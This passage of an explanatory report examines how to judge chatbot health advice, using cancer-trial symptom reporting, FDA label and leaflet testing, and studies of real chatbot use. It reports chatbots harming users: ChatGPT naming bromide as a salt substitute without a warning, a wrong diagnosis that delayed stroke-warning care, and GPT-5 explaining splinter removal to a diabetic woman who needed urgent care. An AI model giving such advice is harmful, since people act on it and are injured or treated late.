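Clinicians' ratings of patients' ability to function predicted death much better than patients' own ratings did. The difference is less certain for fatigue and nausea, where the intervals overlap, and severe pain predicted death about equally well whoever reported it. Basch and colleagues suggest that clinicians, who know the usual course of the disease, held back severe grades until a crisis seemed near. Clinicians reported severe fatigue in 17% of patients, while 37% of patients reported it themselves.

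Patients' reports matched their daily health more closely than clinicians' reports did, as measured by a standard questionnaire on things like mobility, self-care and pain. Some of that match was inevitable because the patients filled in both forms. But patients completed their symptom reports at only 80% of visits, sometimes because they felt too sick, and these gaps may have weakened the link between their reports and death.

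A larger study found patients' reports more useful for prediction. Quinten, Maringwa and colleagues (2011), in *Patient Self-Reports of Symptoms and Clinician Ratings*, analysed 2,279 patients from 14 trials. For four of six symptoms, adding patients' scores to clinicians' significantly improved the prediction of survival. With fatigue, the chance of correctly picking which of two patients would live longer rose from 63% to 67%. The gain was modest, but it came even though patients and clinicians in these trials had agreed poorly (kappas of 0.07 to 0.29, as Atkinson and colleagues report). Two sets of reports can therefore agree poorly and both be informative, so a developer who discarded lay reports because they didn't match clinicians' scores could lose information.

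Patients also seem to benefit when clinicians act on their reports. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* describes a randomised trial, also led by Basch, in which patients reported symptoms electronically every week and the system alerted their clinicians. After six months, these patients' quality of life had improved more often and worsened less often than under standard care.

In *Basch*, an interview in The Cancer Letter, Basch recalls some clinicians saying that their patients didn't really understand their own symptoms. His team then studied how consistently clinicians graded those symptoms and found their grading unreliable.

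### Adverse events in hospital

Patients can report events as well as feelings. Joel Weissman and colleagues interviewed 998 adults who had stayed in Massachusetts hospitals in 2003 and compared their answers with their medical records. The study covered 18 types of event, including infections and drug reactions, according to *Patients reveal adverse events in the hospital that are not documented*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Physicians reviewed the interviews and records in the same way and decided what counted as an adverse event.

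The interviews revealed at least one adverse event for 23% of patients, and the records showed one for 11%. Agreement between the two was low for events of any kind (kappa = 0.20) and somewhat better for serious ones (0.33). The records contained 11 serious events that the hospital could have prevented, and the interviews added another 21. Twelve of those 21 happened before the patient left hospital. In the other nine, symptoms began after the patient went home, so hospital staff could hardly have recorded them.

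The interviews also missed many recorded events. The published rates and kappa imply that only about 5% of patients had an event in both sources, so roughly half of those with an event in their records reported none in their interview. Patients were interviewed six to twelve months after leaving hospital and may have forgotten some events or never known about them.

Most of what patients report holds up under medical review. AHRQ's patient safety site, PSNet, describes a survey of more than 2,000 people recently discharged from Massachusetts hospitals, in which physician reviewers accepted over 70% of the reported events as genuine. As in the study of prescription labels, physicians judged facts that patients had supplied.

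### A version of the scale for patients

The US National Cancer Institute, which maintains the clinicians' scale, responded to the gap by developing a version for patients, PRO-CTCAE. It has 124 questions about 78 symptoms. Depending on the symptom, patients report how often they had it in the past seven days, how bad it was and how much it interfered with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. Researchers ask about the symptoms they expect a treatment to cause, and can let patients add others in their own words.

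Minasian, O'Mara and Mitchell (2022) explain in *Clinician and Patient Reporting of Symptomatic Adverse Events in Cancer Clinical Trials* that patients' scores and clinicians' grades measure somewhat different things. A clinician's grade combines how severe a symptom is with how far it limits the patient and whether it needs treatment. Someone with moderate numbness who keeps falling gets a higher grade than someone with severe numbness who manages normally. Minasian and colleagues therefore warn against reading every difference between the two as under-reporting by clinicians or over-reporting by patients.

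Their warning is fair where patients and clinicians disagree about severity, and it may explain part of the gap in the breast cancer trial. It doesn't explain the results of Di Maio and colleagues. Physicians in that study should have graded even the mildest nausea as 1, but they often entered 0.

The institute advises researchers to present patients' scores alongside clinicians' grades. It has no standard rule for combining a patient's answers about one symptom into a single score. Minasian and colleagues say that clinicians' grades alone should determine whether to delay a dose, reduce it, or stop treatment. Patients' scores describe how well the whole group tolerated the treatment.

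Sometimes the patients' scores confirm what clinicians found, as they did for a new lung cancer drug that clinicians had reported to be well tolerated. In a radiotherapy trial, however, patients reported significantly less diarrhoea and faecal incontinence with intensity-modulated radiotherapy than with the standard kind, a benefit that the clinicians' data had not shown.

### Applying the lesson to chatbot answers

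The cancer studies give no reason to expect lay people to grade chatbot answers well. The patients in those studies were reporting nausea and fatigue, which they felt themselves, while a lay grader judges a text about a condition that nobody has diagnosed. The woman with the sore calf knows best how much it hurts, but she can't feel whether the pain comes from a muscle or a clot, or tell that the chatbot should have asked about her flight. Lay raters often missed medical errors in AI answers.

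Cancer researchers also know the disease and the drug in advance, so they can list the likely side effects. This is harder for chatbot users, who could have almost any illness. If someone feels worse a week after asking about a symptom, the illness may have progressed regardless of the answer. Randomised trials deal with this by comparing groups, since symptoms unrelated to the treatment should be about equally common in each. A survey of chatbot users has no such comparison unless researchers add a comparison group.

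The cancer clinicians, like those who misjudged their patients' literacy, had met their patients, whereas an expert grader never meets the person who will read the answer. In the trials studied by Di Maio and colleagues, the clinicians also had a form that listed the symptom by name, yet they still missed most reports of lost appetite. The percentages don't apply to expert graders, however, because failing to record nausea is a different mistake from failing to foresee that someone will misread a sentence.

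The lesson still applies to what happens after someone acts on an answer. *Against the silence*, a paper on hospital safety, argues for surveying patients partly because they are the only people present at every treatment and consultation. A chatbot user is often the only person present, and can report confusion, delays and costs that no reader of the text, lay or expert, can see. The woman could report that she took "promptly" to mean next week and waited four days. The hoarse man could give the date on which he finally booked an appointment. Someone more anxious could report the bill for a night in an emergency department and the day's wages she lost.

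Researchers would need to ask patients soon afterward, since even people reporting their own symptoms forget some details over longer periods. They would also need clinicians to judge how dangerous the delay was, because four days at home could have killed the woman if she had a clot but would have done no harm if she had a strain.

Users can't report harm they don't recognise. Patients under close care sometimes leave out important symptoms, as clinicians treating melanoma observed in *Patient-Reported Outcomes During Immunotherapy for Metastatic Melanoma*. Someone who learns months later that his hoarseness was cancer may not connect the delay with a chatbot's answer he barely remembers. The people worst affected may be too ill to reply, and Weissman's interviews likewise reached only people well enough to talk. A survey of users would therefore measure confusion and wasted visits fairly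 well but missed illness badly, unless researchers also tracked later diagnoses and deaths.

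## Trials that measure what people understand and do

Following up with users can reveal harm only after it has happened. Drug regulators have to decide in advance whether people can safely use a medicine without a clinician, so they have manufacturers test this on the public. Participants read the label and say what they would do, or in some studies buy the drug and take it. Researchers then score what participants say or do against a clinical reference, rather than asking them to rate the label. Researchers have started to test AI health advice in a similar way, but each study described here leaves out part of what a regulator would ask for.

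### Three tests for over-the-counter drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends three kinds of study, each closer to real life than the one before.

A label comprehension study tests whether people understand a drug label and can apply it to somebody else. One sample question in the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives the age and weight of a woman's son and asks how many teaspoons he should have. Another asks whether Sally, who is pregnant, can take the drug. Someone guessing would answer this yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so the FDA wants an open-ended follow-up question to check the person's reasoning.

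A self-selection study checks whether people can apply a drug's label to their own health. According to FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), the interviewer should first ask "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" and then "Why do you say that?" The interviewer shouldn't ask whether participants would do anything before using it, because people who feel obliged to answer may say they would talk to their doctor. Questions about medical history should come last, since asking about diabetes would hint that diabetes matters.

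In an actual use study, people take the drug, and the researchers check whether they follow the directions.

The hoarse man could take part in all three. A comprehension question might describe Tom, who has been hoarse for a month apart from one good weekend, and ask whether he should see a doctor now. A self-selection question would ask the man himself, "Is it okay for you to wait?", and then "Why?" His reason would show that he was counting from tonight. The equivalent of an actual-use study would record the date he saw a doctor.

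The FDA treats comprehension, self-selection and actual use separately because comprehension results do not predict how people will behave, and someone who chooses correctly may still use the drug wrongly. It tells companies not to ask about intended behaviour in self-selection studies, and to run an actual use study if they want to know what people will do. By that standard, much of the research on chatbots is weak. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mostly on self-reported perceptions and use.

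Companies must set a pass mark beforehand and justify it by how dangerous a mistake would be. A study passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above that mark, so a smaller study needs a higher score to pass. The FDA also wants companies to include enough participants with low literacy to analyse them separately, and to test participants' reading, because years of schooling are a poor measure of literacy.

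### Letting the reader decide, or the software

The drug company Merck tried several times to sell lovastatin, a statin, without a prescription. For its third attempt since 2000, it tested a new label on more than 1,400 people in a mock shop with a pharmacist on hand. About 72% correctly judged whether the drug suited them, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*. But most of the correct decisions were refusals. In one arm of 662 people, 439 correctly turned the drug down and 34 correctly chose it.

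The FDA's guidance sorts such decisions into four groups:

| | Drug is suitable | Drug is not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug | A (correct) | B (incorrect) |
| Turned it down | C (incorrect) | D (correct) |

A company can then report different success rates. The share of all decisions that were correct is (A + D) / (A + B + C + D), which gives the 72%. The share of people choosing the drug who were right to do so is A / (A + B). KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Rejects Merck Statin Mevacor for OTC Status* reports that about a quarter of the participants would have taken the pills without being at high enough risk. In an arm of 662 people, that is about 165, compared with the 34 who chose the drug correctly, so the second share was only about one in six. The FDA's advisers voted 11–2 that the study had not shown that consumers could choose appropriately.

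Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic and colleagues built a web app so that users did not have to judge for themselves whether rosuvastatin, another statin, was suitable for them. Users typed in their cholesterol, blood pressure, other medicines and some personal details. The app applied the official treatment guidelines and displayed "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use".

In their first study, *Technology-Assisted Self-Selection of Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* (2021), the app's decision matched a clinician's for 481 of 500 people. Most of these matches (458) were again rejections, but the app was also right about 23 of the 26 people it accepted. It wrongly rejected 14 people, more than a third of those eligible for the drug.

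The next study, TACTiC, followed people who bought and took the drug. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* describes the method. Of 12,624 people who completed the app's assessment, 10,332 were told "Do not use". The rest could book a virtual visit with a clinician, and 1,196 joined the study. The clinician judged their eligibility from an interview and verified laboratory and blood pressure results, without knowing what they had typed into the app. The app and the clinician agreed in 90.7% of cases.

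Participants then paid for the pills themselves. After six months, their LDL ("bad") cholesterol had fallen by 35.5% on average. Pill counts suggested that the 910 people who still qualified at every reassessment took about 95% of their doses. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) reports that 27 participants had serious adverse events, including one sudden death. The researchers did not attribute any of these events to the study.

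| Study | Who applied the criteria | How often acceptance was right |
|---|---|---|
| Lovastatin, mock shop | The reader, from a label | About one in six |
| Rosuvastatin, 2021 | A web app | 23 of 26 |
| Rosuvastatin, TACTiC | A web app | 90.7% (including "Ask a doctor") |

Consumers in TACTiC had to enter the right numbers, and the app did the selecting, although supporters describe the trial as showing that consumers can select a statin correctly. Nissen similarly says that earlier attempts relied too much on reading labels, "which consumers don't tend to do well". The comparison with lovastatin is imperfect because the drugs had different criteria and only 4% of TACTiC's participants had limited literacy. AstraZeneca, which sells rosuvastatin, also paid for the study. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between one in six and nine in ten.

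Chatbots usually work more like the lovastatin label. The answer about the sore calf listed warning signs and left the woman to decide whether they applied to her. A tool built like the statin app would have asked her about each sign and any recent flights before telling her what to do.

TACTiC also didn't count wrong refusals, because the 10,332 people whom the app turned away never saw the study's clinicians. If the app made them as often as in 2021 (14 of 472 refusals, or 3%), there were about 300. Someone wrongly refused a statin loses some protection against heart disease but can still get a prescription. This gap would matter more in a trial of a symptom checker, because researchers would never examine the people it had told to stay at home, who are the most likely to be harmed by a mistake.

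### The leaflet in the box

European law requires companies to consult patients about the leaflet that comes with a medicine. *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), a copy of a 2009 European Commission guideline published by Kosovo's medicines agency (AKPPM), describes the usual test. An interviewer shows the leaflet to at least 20 people who can imagine needing the medicine and asks them 12 to 15 questions. The questions use different words from the leaflet and come in a different order, so participants can't answer by matching phrases. They have to find the information and explain in their own words what it means or what they would do.

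The Commission tells companies to exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists from the leaflet test. It suggests including people who find written information difficult and people who don't use documents at work. Chatbot developers do almost the opposite. Experts contribute before the leaflet test, when the company decides which messages matter most and writes down the correct answers.

For a leaflet to pass, 90% of participants must find the information and 90% of those must show that they understand it. That comes to 81%, which the Commission treats as 16 people out of 20. The leaflet must reach this mark on every question, so a good result on storage can't make up for a bad one on overdose. Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, still applied the same mark in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), although the instructions refer to "literate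 adults", which is less inclusive than the Commission's advice.

Twenty people is a small sample. If only 70% of patients would understand a particular warning, the leaflet would still pass on that question about 24% of the time. Under the FDA's confidence-interval rule, 16 correct answers out of 20 would show only that at least 56% of patients understand. Having to pass every question makes the test harder. If 90% of patients understood each of 12 points, and the answers were independent, a leaflet would pass all 12 only about 59% of the time. Companies can revise the leaflet and test it again on new people, and the main purpose of testing is to improve the leaflet.

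A leaflet can therefore pass even if four people in 20 would get an important point wrong. In the earlier model, expert grades begin to understate harm when 4.4% of the people who read a correct chatbot answer act wrongly and come to harm. A rate of four in 20 would be several times that. Most misunderstandings of a leaflet probably don't lead to harm, and the patient can also ask a pharmacist.

Another weakness of leaflet tests as a model for chatbots is that the interviewer asks about a warning, which prompts the participant to look for it. The woman with the calf problem might well have found the line about blood clots if someone had asked her when a swollen leg is dangerous, but at home nobody asked, and she was looking for stretches. A good test of a chatbot answer would therefore start by asking people what they would do now, before asking anything that points to the warning.

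### Reading an HIV test at home

HIV self-tests allow an unusually direct comparison of lay people with professionals, because both can read the same result. *Reliability of HIV rapid diagnostic tests for self-testing* (Figueroa, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 studies that compared people's self-test results with a health worker's. The pooled kappa was 0.98 when someone had first shown participants what to do, and 0.97 when they had only the instructions and remote help such as a phone line. This agreement is far better than that between clinicians on most of the chatbot ratings described earlier. The most common mistake affecting the results was in collecting the blood or saliva.

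The kappas in individual studies ranged from 0.277 to 0.99, and they are a poor guide to how many infections people missed. In a study of 202 pregnant women in India, kappa was only 0.57 even though the women and the health workers agreed 98% of the time. Only two of the women had HIV, and the three disagreements were all about whether a test was negative or invalid, so nobody missed a positive result. *Sensitivity and specificity of OraQuick® HIV self-test* reports a kappa of 0.95 among 2,566 people in Zambia, but they read nine of the 239 positive tests as negative and were unsure about another five.

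Agreement can also be much worse than the pooled figures suggest. In *Comparison of practicability and effectiveness between unassisted HIV self-testing and directly assisted*, a randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 93.2% of people who had help in person read their result correctly, compared with 86.9% of those who did not (kappas of 0.69 and 0.44). But the assisted group made the more dangerous mistake of reading a quarter of its positive results as negative. The unassisted group mistook a sixth of its positives for invalid tests, which people would presumably repeat. There may have been very few positives in either group.

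Lay readers do worst when the result is unclear. *Performance and usability evaluation of the INSTI HIV self-test in Kenya* had 91 people read dummy tests that the manufacturer had prepared. All 91 recognised the clear positive, negative and invalid results, but only 31 recognised a weak positive, and the other 60 weren't sure what it was.

A chatbot's advice is often ambiguous, like a weak positive test result. "Go to an emergency department now" is hard to misread, but a reader hoping for reassurance can find it in "this is probably a strain, although swelling is occasionally a sign of a clot." The Kenyan participants at least knew they were unsure and so could ask someone, whereas the woman with the calf problem had no such doubt to prompt her to ask.

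### Choosing a level of care with AI advice

The trial by Kopka and colleagues is the closest thing here to a label comprehension study of AI advice. In March 2024, they paid 600 German residents without medical training to each read one of 27 symptom descriptions, which real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem themselves. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks structured questions, and chose again.

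| Advice from | Participants | Right level of care before | Right level of care after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 301 | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 299 | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada's advice was right in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%. If everyone had followed it, participants would have gained about 17 percentage points, but they gained about 11. An estimate based on the app's score alone would therefore have had the right direction but been too large, because some people didn't follow good advice.

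ChatGPT's result is harder to interpret. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that language models working alone chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. If ChatGPT's replies in the trial were near the top of the models' range, participants ignored or misread much correct advice. If the replies were near the bottom, participants had little to gain, and a trial this size could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points.

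The flat total could also hide opposite changes, with some people moving from waiting to seeing a doctor and others moving the other way. Overall accuracy counts a needless ambulance and an ignored emergency as one mistake each, just as the 72% for lovastatin combined wrong choices with wrong refusals. Separate results for right and wrong replies would be even more useful, because they would give estimates of m and d.

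Kopka and colleagues also watched 24 people, mostly highly educated friends, relatives and acquaintances of the interviewers, use one of the two systems while thinking aloud. The participants used it to gather and analyse information but made the final decision themselves. Some complained that responses were generic, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. When the advice contradicted what they already thought, participants tended to treat the problem as more urgent and see a doctor. This is a fairly safe way to resolve a disagreement, but people can only do it if they notice the contradiction.

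Participants in the randomised trial never answered Ada's questions themselves, so doing so can't explain Ada's advantage. The lead author and two assistants had each entered the symptoms into the app, and participants saw a screen with the result that most of the three obtained. For ChatGPT, the researchers pasted in the whole description and asked how urgent it was. This kept the advice the same for everyone with the same case, but it meant that participants couldn't leave out an important fact or ask what a reply meant, both of which can affect how well a conversation goes.

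The participants were about 31 years old on average and earned €0.53 for about four minutes' work, plus €0.06 if their final decision was correct. The bonus gave them some reason to think, but much less than they would have had if they were worried about a blood clot of their own. OpenAI has since replaced the model several times. A newer one would probably give more accurate advice, but we can't tell from the trial how much more of that advice people would follow.

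### Interviewing the user first

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with their own symptoms. The researchers offered an experimental Google chatbot in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026, and 13,917 unpaid volunteers completed at least one conversation. Each was randomly assigned to one of five versions of the chatbot. One version worked like an ordinary chatbot, using Gemini 2.0 Flash with little more than instructions to stick to health and list possible diagnoses. The other four drew more information out of the user. Two of these covered the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when a symptom started and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions.

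The chatbot's diagnosis counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis a clinician had given the user. Participants could report a clinician's diagnosis right after the conversation or two weeks later, and 1,228 did. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the ordinary chatbot, by an average of 27.6%. The versions that asked standard medical questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

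This is good evidence that the user's first message is a weak point and that a chatbot can partly make up for it. The version with fixed questions asked about existing risk factors, so it might have learned that the woman with the calf problem was taking the pill. A clinician grading one answer to one typed message can say that the chatbot should have asked, but can't know what the user would have replied.

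Experts also tended to rank the chatbot's diagnoses highly. For 517 of the conversations, two clinicians each read the transcript and listed possible diagnoses. A third clinician then ranked their lists and the chatbot's without knowing who had written which. The chatbot's list came first more than half the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The clinicians might have written better lists if they had been able to question the patients themselves.

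But the study can't show whether experts' approval predicts what users do, because Breda and colleagues scored the diagnoses, not the users' decisions. A list with "muscle strain" at the top and "blood clot" in fifth place would count as accurate for someone with a clot. The woman with the calf problem received almost the same answer and stayed at home. Breda and colleagues also told participants in the consent form that the study was not medical care, which may have made them less likely to rely on it.

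Another problem is that the accuracy figures cover only the 9% or so of participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Someone who read a reassuring list, stayed at home and got worse would be missing unless they later saw a clinician and reported back during the study. Breda and colleagues found that people who reported a diagnosis were similar to the rest in age, gender, weight and type of illness. For most of the others, however, the only record of the illness was the chatbot's own diagnosis, so the comparison would have counted a clot as a strain if the chatbot had made that mistake.

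Accuracy was similar in a second group of 1,509 people from a general survey panel (72.6%, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users), so the result probably doesn't depend on owning a fitness tracker. The follow-up message two weeks later would have been a good place to ask what people had done about their symptoms and when. Those two questions would have made this very large study of diagnosis a study of behaviour as well, although clinicians would still have had to judge whether each decision was right.

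### Setting a test for chatbots

A company can test a leaflet once because every copy is the same. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a pass for one answer is little evidence that the next would pass. Researchers would have to test a sample of answers to typical questions, with different readers for each answer, and repeat the test when the model changed. European regulators sometimes let a company rely on an earlier test of a similar leaflet. Developers who wanted the same for a new version of a chatbot would need to show that its answers were similar to the earlier version's in the ways that affect readers.

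The rarer harmful misreadings have to be, the more readers a trial needs. Suppose a developer whose chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong wants to show that m is below the 4.4% break-even point. Under the FDA's confidence-interval rule, 82 readers of correct answers would be enough if none of them chose a harmful act. If only 2% of answers are wrong, the break-even point drops to 0.8% and the minimum rises to 460 readers. A few readers would probably choose a harmful act, so a realistic study would need more.

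Experts would still supply the reference answers, which can be wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error, so some of the diagnoses they used to score the chatbot were probably mistaken. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews four studies of older, rule-based tools that patients used themselves. Three took a nurse's or physician's triage decision as the standard, and the fourth looked at the care people used in the next 48 hours. The fourth is closer to a study of actual use, but going to hospital doesn't prove that somebody needed to go.

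The FDA sensibly lets companies specify in advance "mitigating factors" that make a seemingly wrong decision acceptable. For example, a participant might choose a drug for people 55 and over, knowing the age limit, when they are 54 and have a birthday next month. A chatbot study could likewise accept an emergency department as a reasonable choice for someone who needs a doctor tonight when no clinic is open. The researchers would have to ask participants for their reasons and set the rules before seeing the results.

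The hardest part is testing people with real symptoms safely, since researchers can't let someone with a possible clot wait until Monday. They could borrow from TACTiC and have a clinician interview each user soon after the chat, without first seeing the chatbot's answer. The user would already have recorded what she planned to do and when. The clinician could then ask about the flight and the pill, decide how soon she needed care, and send her to hospital that evening if necessary. The researchers would not learn whether she would have gone by herself, but the clinician would catch the misreading before it harmed her. The study would also have to include the people whom the chatbot had told to stay at home.

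## Records of real use and reported injuries

Outside trials, people ask chatbots about their symptoms with no clinician to catch a misreading. Logs record their conversations, and medical journals occasionally report an injury. These records show some of the ways people are harmed, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned a particular person's symptoms, test results or condition, and one in seven of those were about someone other than the user, such as a child or parent. Another 40% asked for general information. Some of these were probably personal too, since someone asking about the side effects of a diabetes drug may have just started taking it. A language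 model sorted the conversations from short summaries, and no researcher read the originals. This protected users' privacy, but the study can't show whether the answers were good.

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined the answers ChatGPT gave to real users. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 health conversations. Depending on the country, 46% to 64% of these conversations were about the user's own health.

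### Right for the message, wrong for the person

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected about 11,000 real health conversations in English between people and chatbots. The average user message had 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words, and it would be hard to fit an age, a medical history and a list of medicines into that. In 55% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Some users left out something important. For example, one asked how to lower a lab result and only later mentioned a clinician's view that it was genetic. Paruchuri and colleagues didn't count how often such omissions happened.

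Counting is difficult because, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out, a missing fact leaves no trace in the message. The model can fill in the missing value itself. The question from the woman with the sore calf looks complete, and if the chatbot answered as though she hadn't flown recently, a grader couldn't tell from the answer.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella came closest to a count. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score ChatGPT's replies for safety from 1 to 7, and gave each conversation the score of its worst reply. They then built a profile of each user from health facts mentioned in earlier conversations and had the model rescore the replies using the profile. Of the 5,657 conversations with a profile, 29.3% were rated high-risk (a score of 3 or below) without it and 44.9% with it. About a quarter of the conversations rated acceptable without the profile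 were rated high-risk with it.

In one of them, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to an Indian user who wanted to tone up. The conversation scored 6, but the score fell to 1 when the grading took into account the user's earlier mention of surgery on the small intestine, because heavy lifting could cause a hernia. The advice was fine for most people who might have typed that message, so a physician or lay grader who saw only the text would have had little reason to object.

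This problem differs from misreading because the user could understand the advice perfectly, follow it and get hurt. In the earlier model, such an answer counts toward e, the share of answers that are wrong. Graders who see only the text will mark it as right, so they will underestimate e. Recruiting lay graders won't help unless they are the people who asked the questions.

The figure of one in four may well be too high. The second set of instructions told the model to look for the user's vulnerabilities and let it take off a point if there were several. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the scores for likelihood of harm, severity of harm and adequacy of warnings all moved in the same direction, on scales that had not changed. But a model told to look for vulnerabilities might mark down all three anyway. Scoring some conversations with another user's profile would have tested this.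 No clinician checked the scores. The figure could also be too low, because the profiles contained only what people had told ChatGPT and would omit a flight or prescription they never mentioned.

The high-risk rate also rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries. This doesn't show that newer models give worse advice, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to be flagged even if each reply is equally safe. If 5% of replies were high-risk, a conversation with one reply would have a 5% chance of being flagged, and one with five replies would have a 23% chance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest longer conversations as a possible cause, and claim only that risk did not fall.

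A chatbot can ask for missing information, but that may not fully solve the problem. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which language models did much worse when they received information over several turns than when they received it all at the start.

### False premises

Other messages include a fact that isn't true. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to search 33,090 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply, looking for cases in which the clinician had corrected a mistaken assumption instead of answering the question as asked. They ended up with 1,103, or 3.3%. A physician checked 60 questions that the search had passed over and found one more case, which suggests the true share is nearer 5%. Clinicians replying for free may also leave some mistakes uncorrected.

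False premises may be more common when people ask about treatment. Paruchuri and colleagues found that about 23% of messages seeking a treatment recommendation were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for a particular condition. Many of these are harmless because the drug may be the right one. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions. One judged 26 of the proposed treatments inappropriate and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18 of these (a kappa of about 0.48). If the sample is typical, both clinicians would object to the treatment proposed in roughly 6% of messages seeking treatment advice, and at least one would object in roughly 11%.

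Chatbots often correct a false premise and then answer the question anyway. Sambara and colleagues gave 100 of the forum questions to several models. GPT-5 challenged a false assumption in 88% of its answers but still provided information that relied on one in 73%, so it must have done both in at least 61%. Claude Opus 4.5 provided such information in 60% of its answers. Both models now have successors.

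In an example modelled on the forum posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin says that her stubbed toe has turned red and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to be seen in person straight away, because infections in diabetic feet can spread quickly. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, and then explained how to remove it. An expert grader whose rubric asked for a warning would have to give the answer credit. Physicians examined ten answers closely, and in three of them the correction took up 5% or less of the text.

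The test is strict, since any instructions for removing the splinter counted against the model even if the answer also included advice that she go to hospital. Nobody tested whether patients would follow the warning or the instructions.

In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), physicians gave GPT-4-Turbo's answers to real questions about cancer an average score of 4.13, compared with 3.20 for answers by human social workers. The physicians also noticed that the models often left patients' false assumptions uncorrected. The average score did not reflect this problem, so a developer would do better to ask graders separately whether each answer corrects false assumptions in the question.

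### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements. His chloride reading was unusually high, which can happen when bromide in the blood interferes with the test. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric treatment. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

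When he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove the chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He recovered during three weeks in hospital.

The physicians established that bromide had poisoned the patient, and they had his account of why he took it. They had no access to his ChatGPT conversation, so they could not establish what answer he had received, and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer, but doesn't establish that he received one. The physicians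 thought the swap he read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

His question is also missing, and it matters just as much. If he asked only what can replace chloride, "bromide" is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, and a grader might have passed it. If he said he wanted something to put on his food, any clinician should have failed that answer. We therefore can't tell from this case whether expert grading would have caught the danger. He also had his own ideas from studying nutrition at college, and he regarded the diet as a personal experiment.

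Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. Those terms have evidently not stopped people from using ChatGPT that way. The particular mistake in this case may now be rare. Illingworth (2026), in an informal test for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots and none of them repeated the mistake, though he thought they left out too much.

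### Care delayed and care hastened

Delayed care is probably a more common harm than bromide poisoning. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT and got treatment significantly late. A transient ischemic attack is a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. It is often a warning of a stroke, so a delay of hours can matter.

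Chatbots can also get people to hospital sooner. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a man in his early sixties who had a heart attack one morning in August 2025. He had chest discomfort, a cold sweat and pain in his lower teeth, and put them down to his teeth or tiredness. His pulse and blood pressure looked fairly normal to him, and the nearby heart clinics were closed. When the pain didn't go away, he typed his symptoms into a chatbot, which the report credits with prompting him to seek emergency care. He had been hesitating until then, though he might have called for help eventually.

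In a survey in Saudi Arabia, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% of participants reported postponing a visit to a physician because an AI tool reassured them, and 25.3% reported seeking care because one recommended it. These figures don't cancel out, because some visits in both groups would have been unnecessary and nobody checked which. It is also unclear what people would have done without the chatbot. According to interviews in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people tend to consult AI when symptoms are worrying but not clearly serious, or when getting care is inconvenient, so many of them might have waited anyway.

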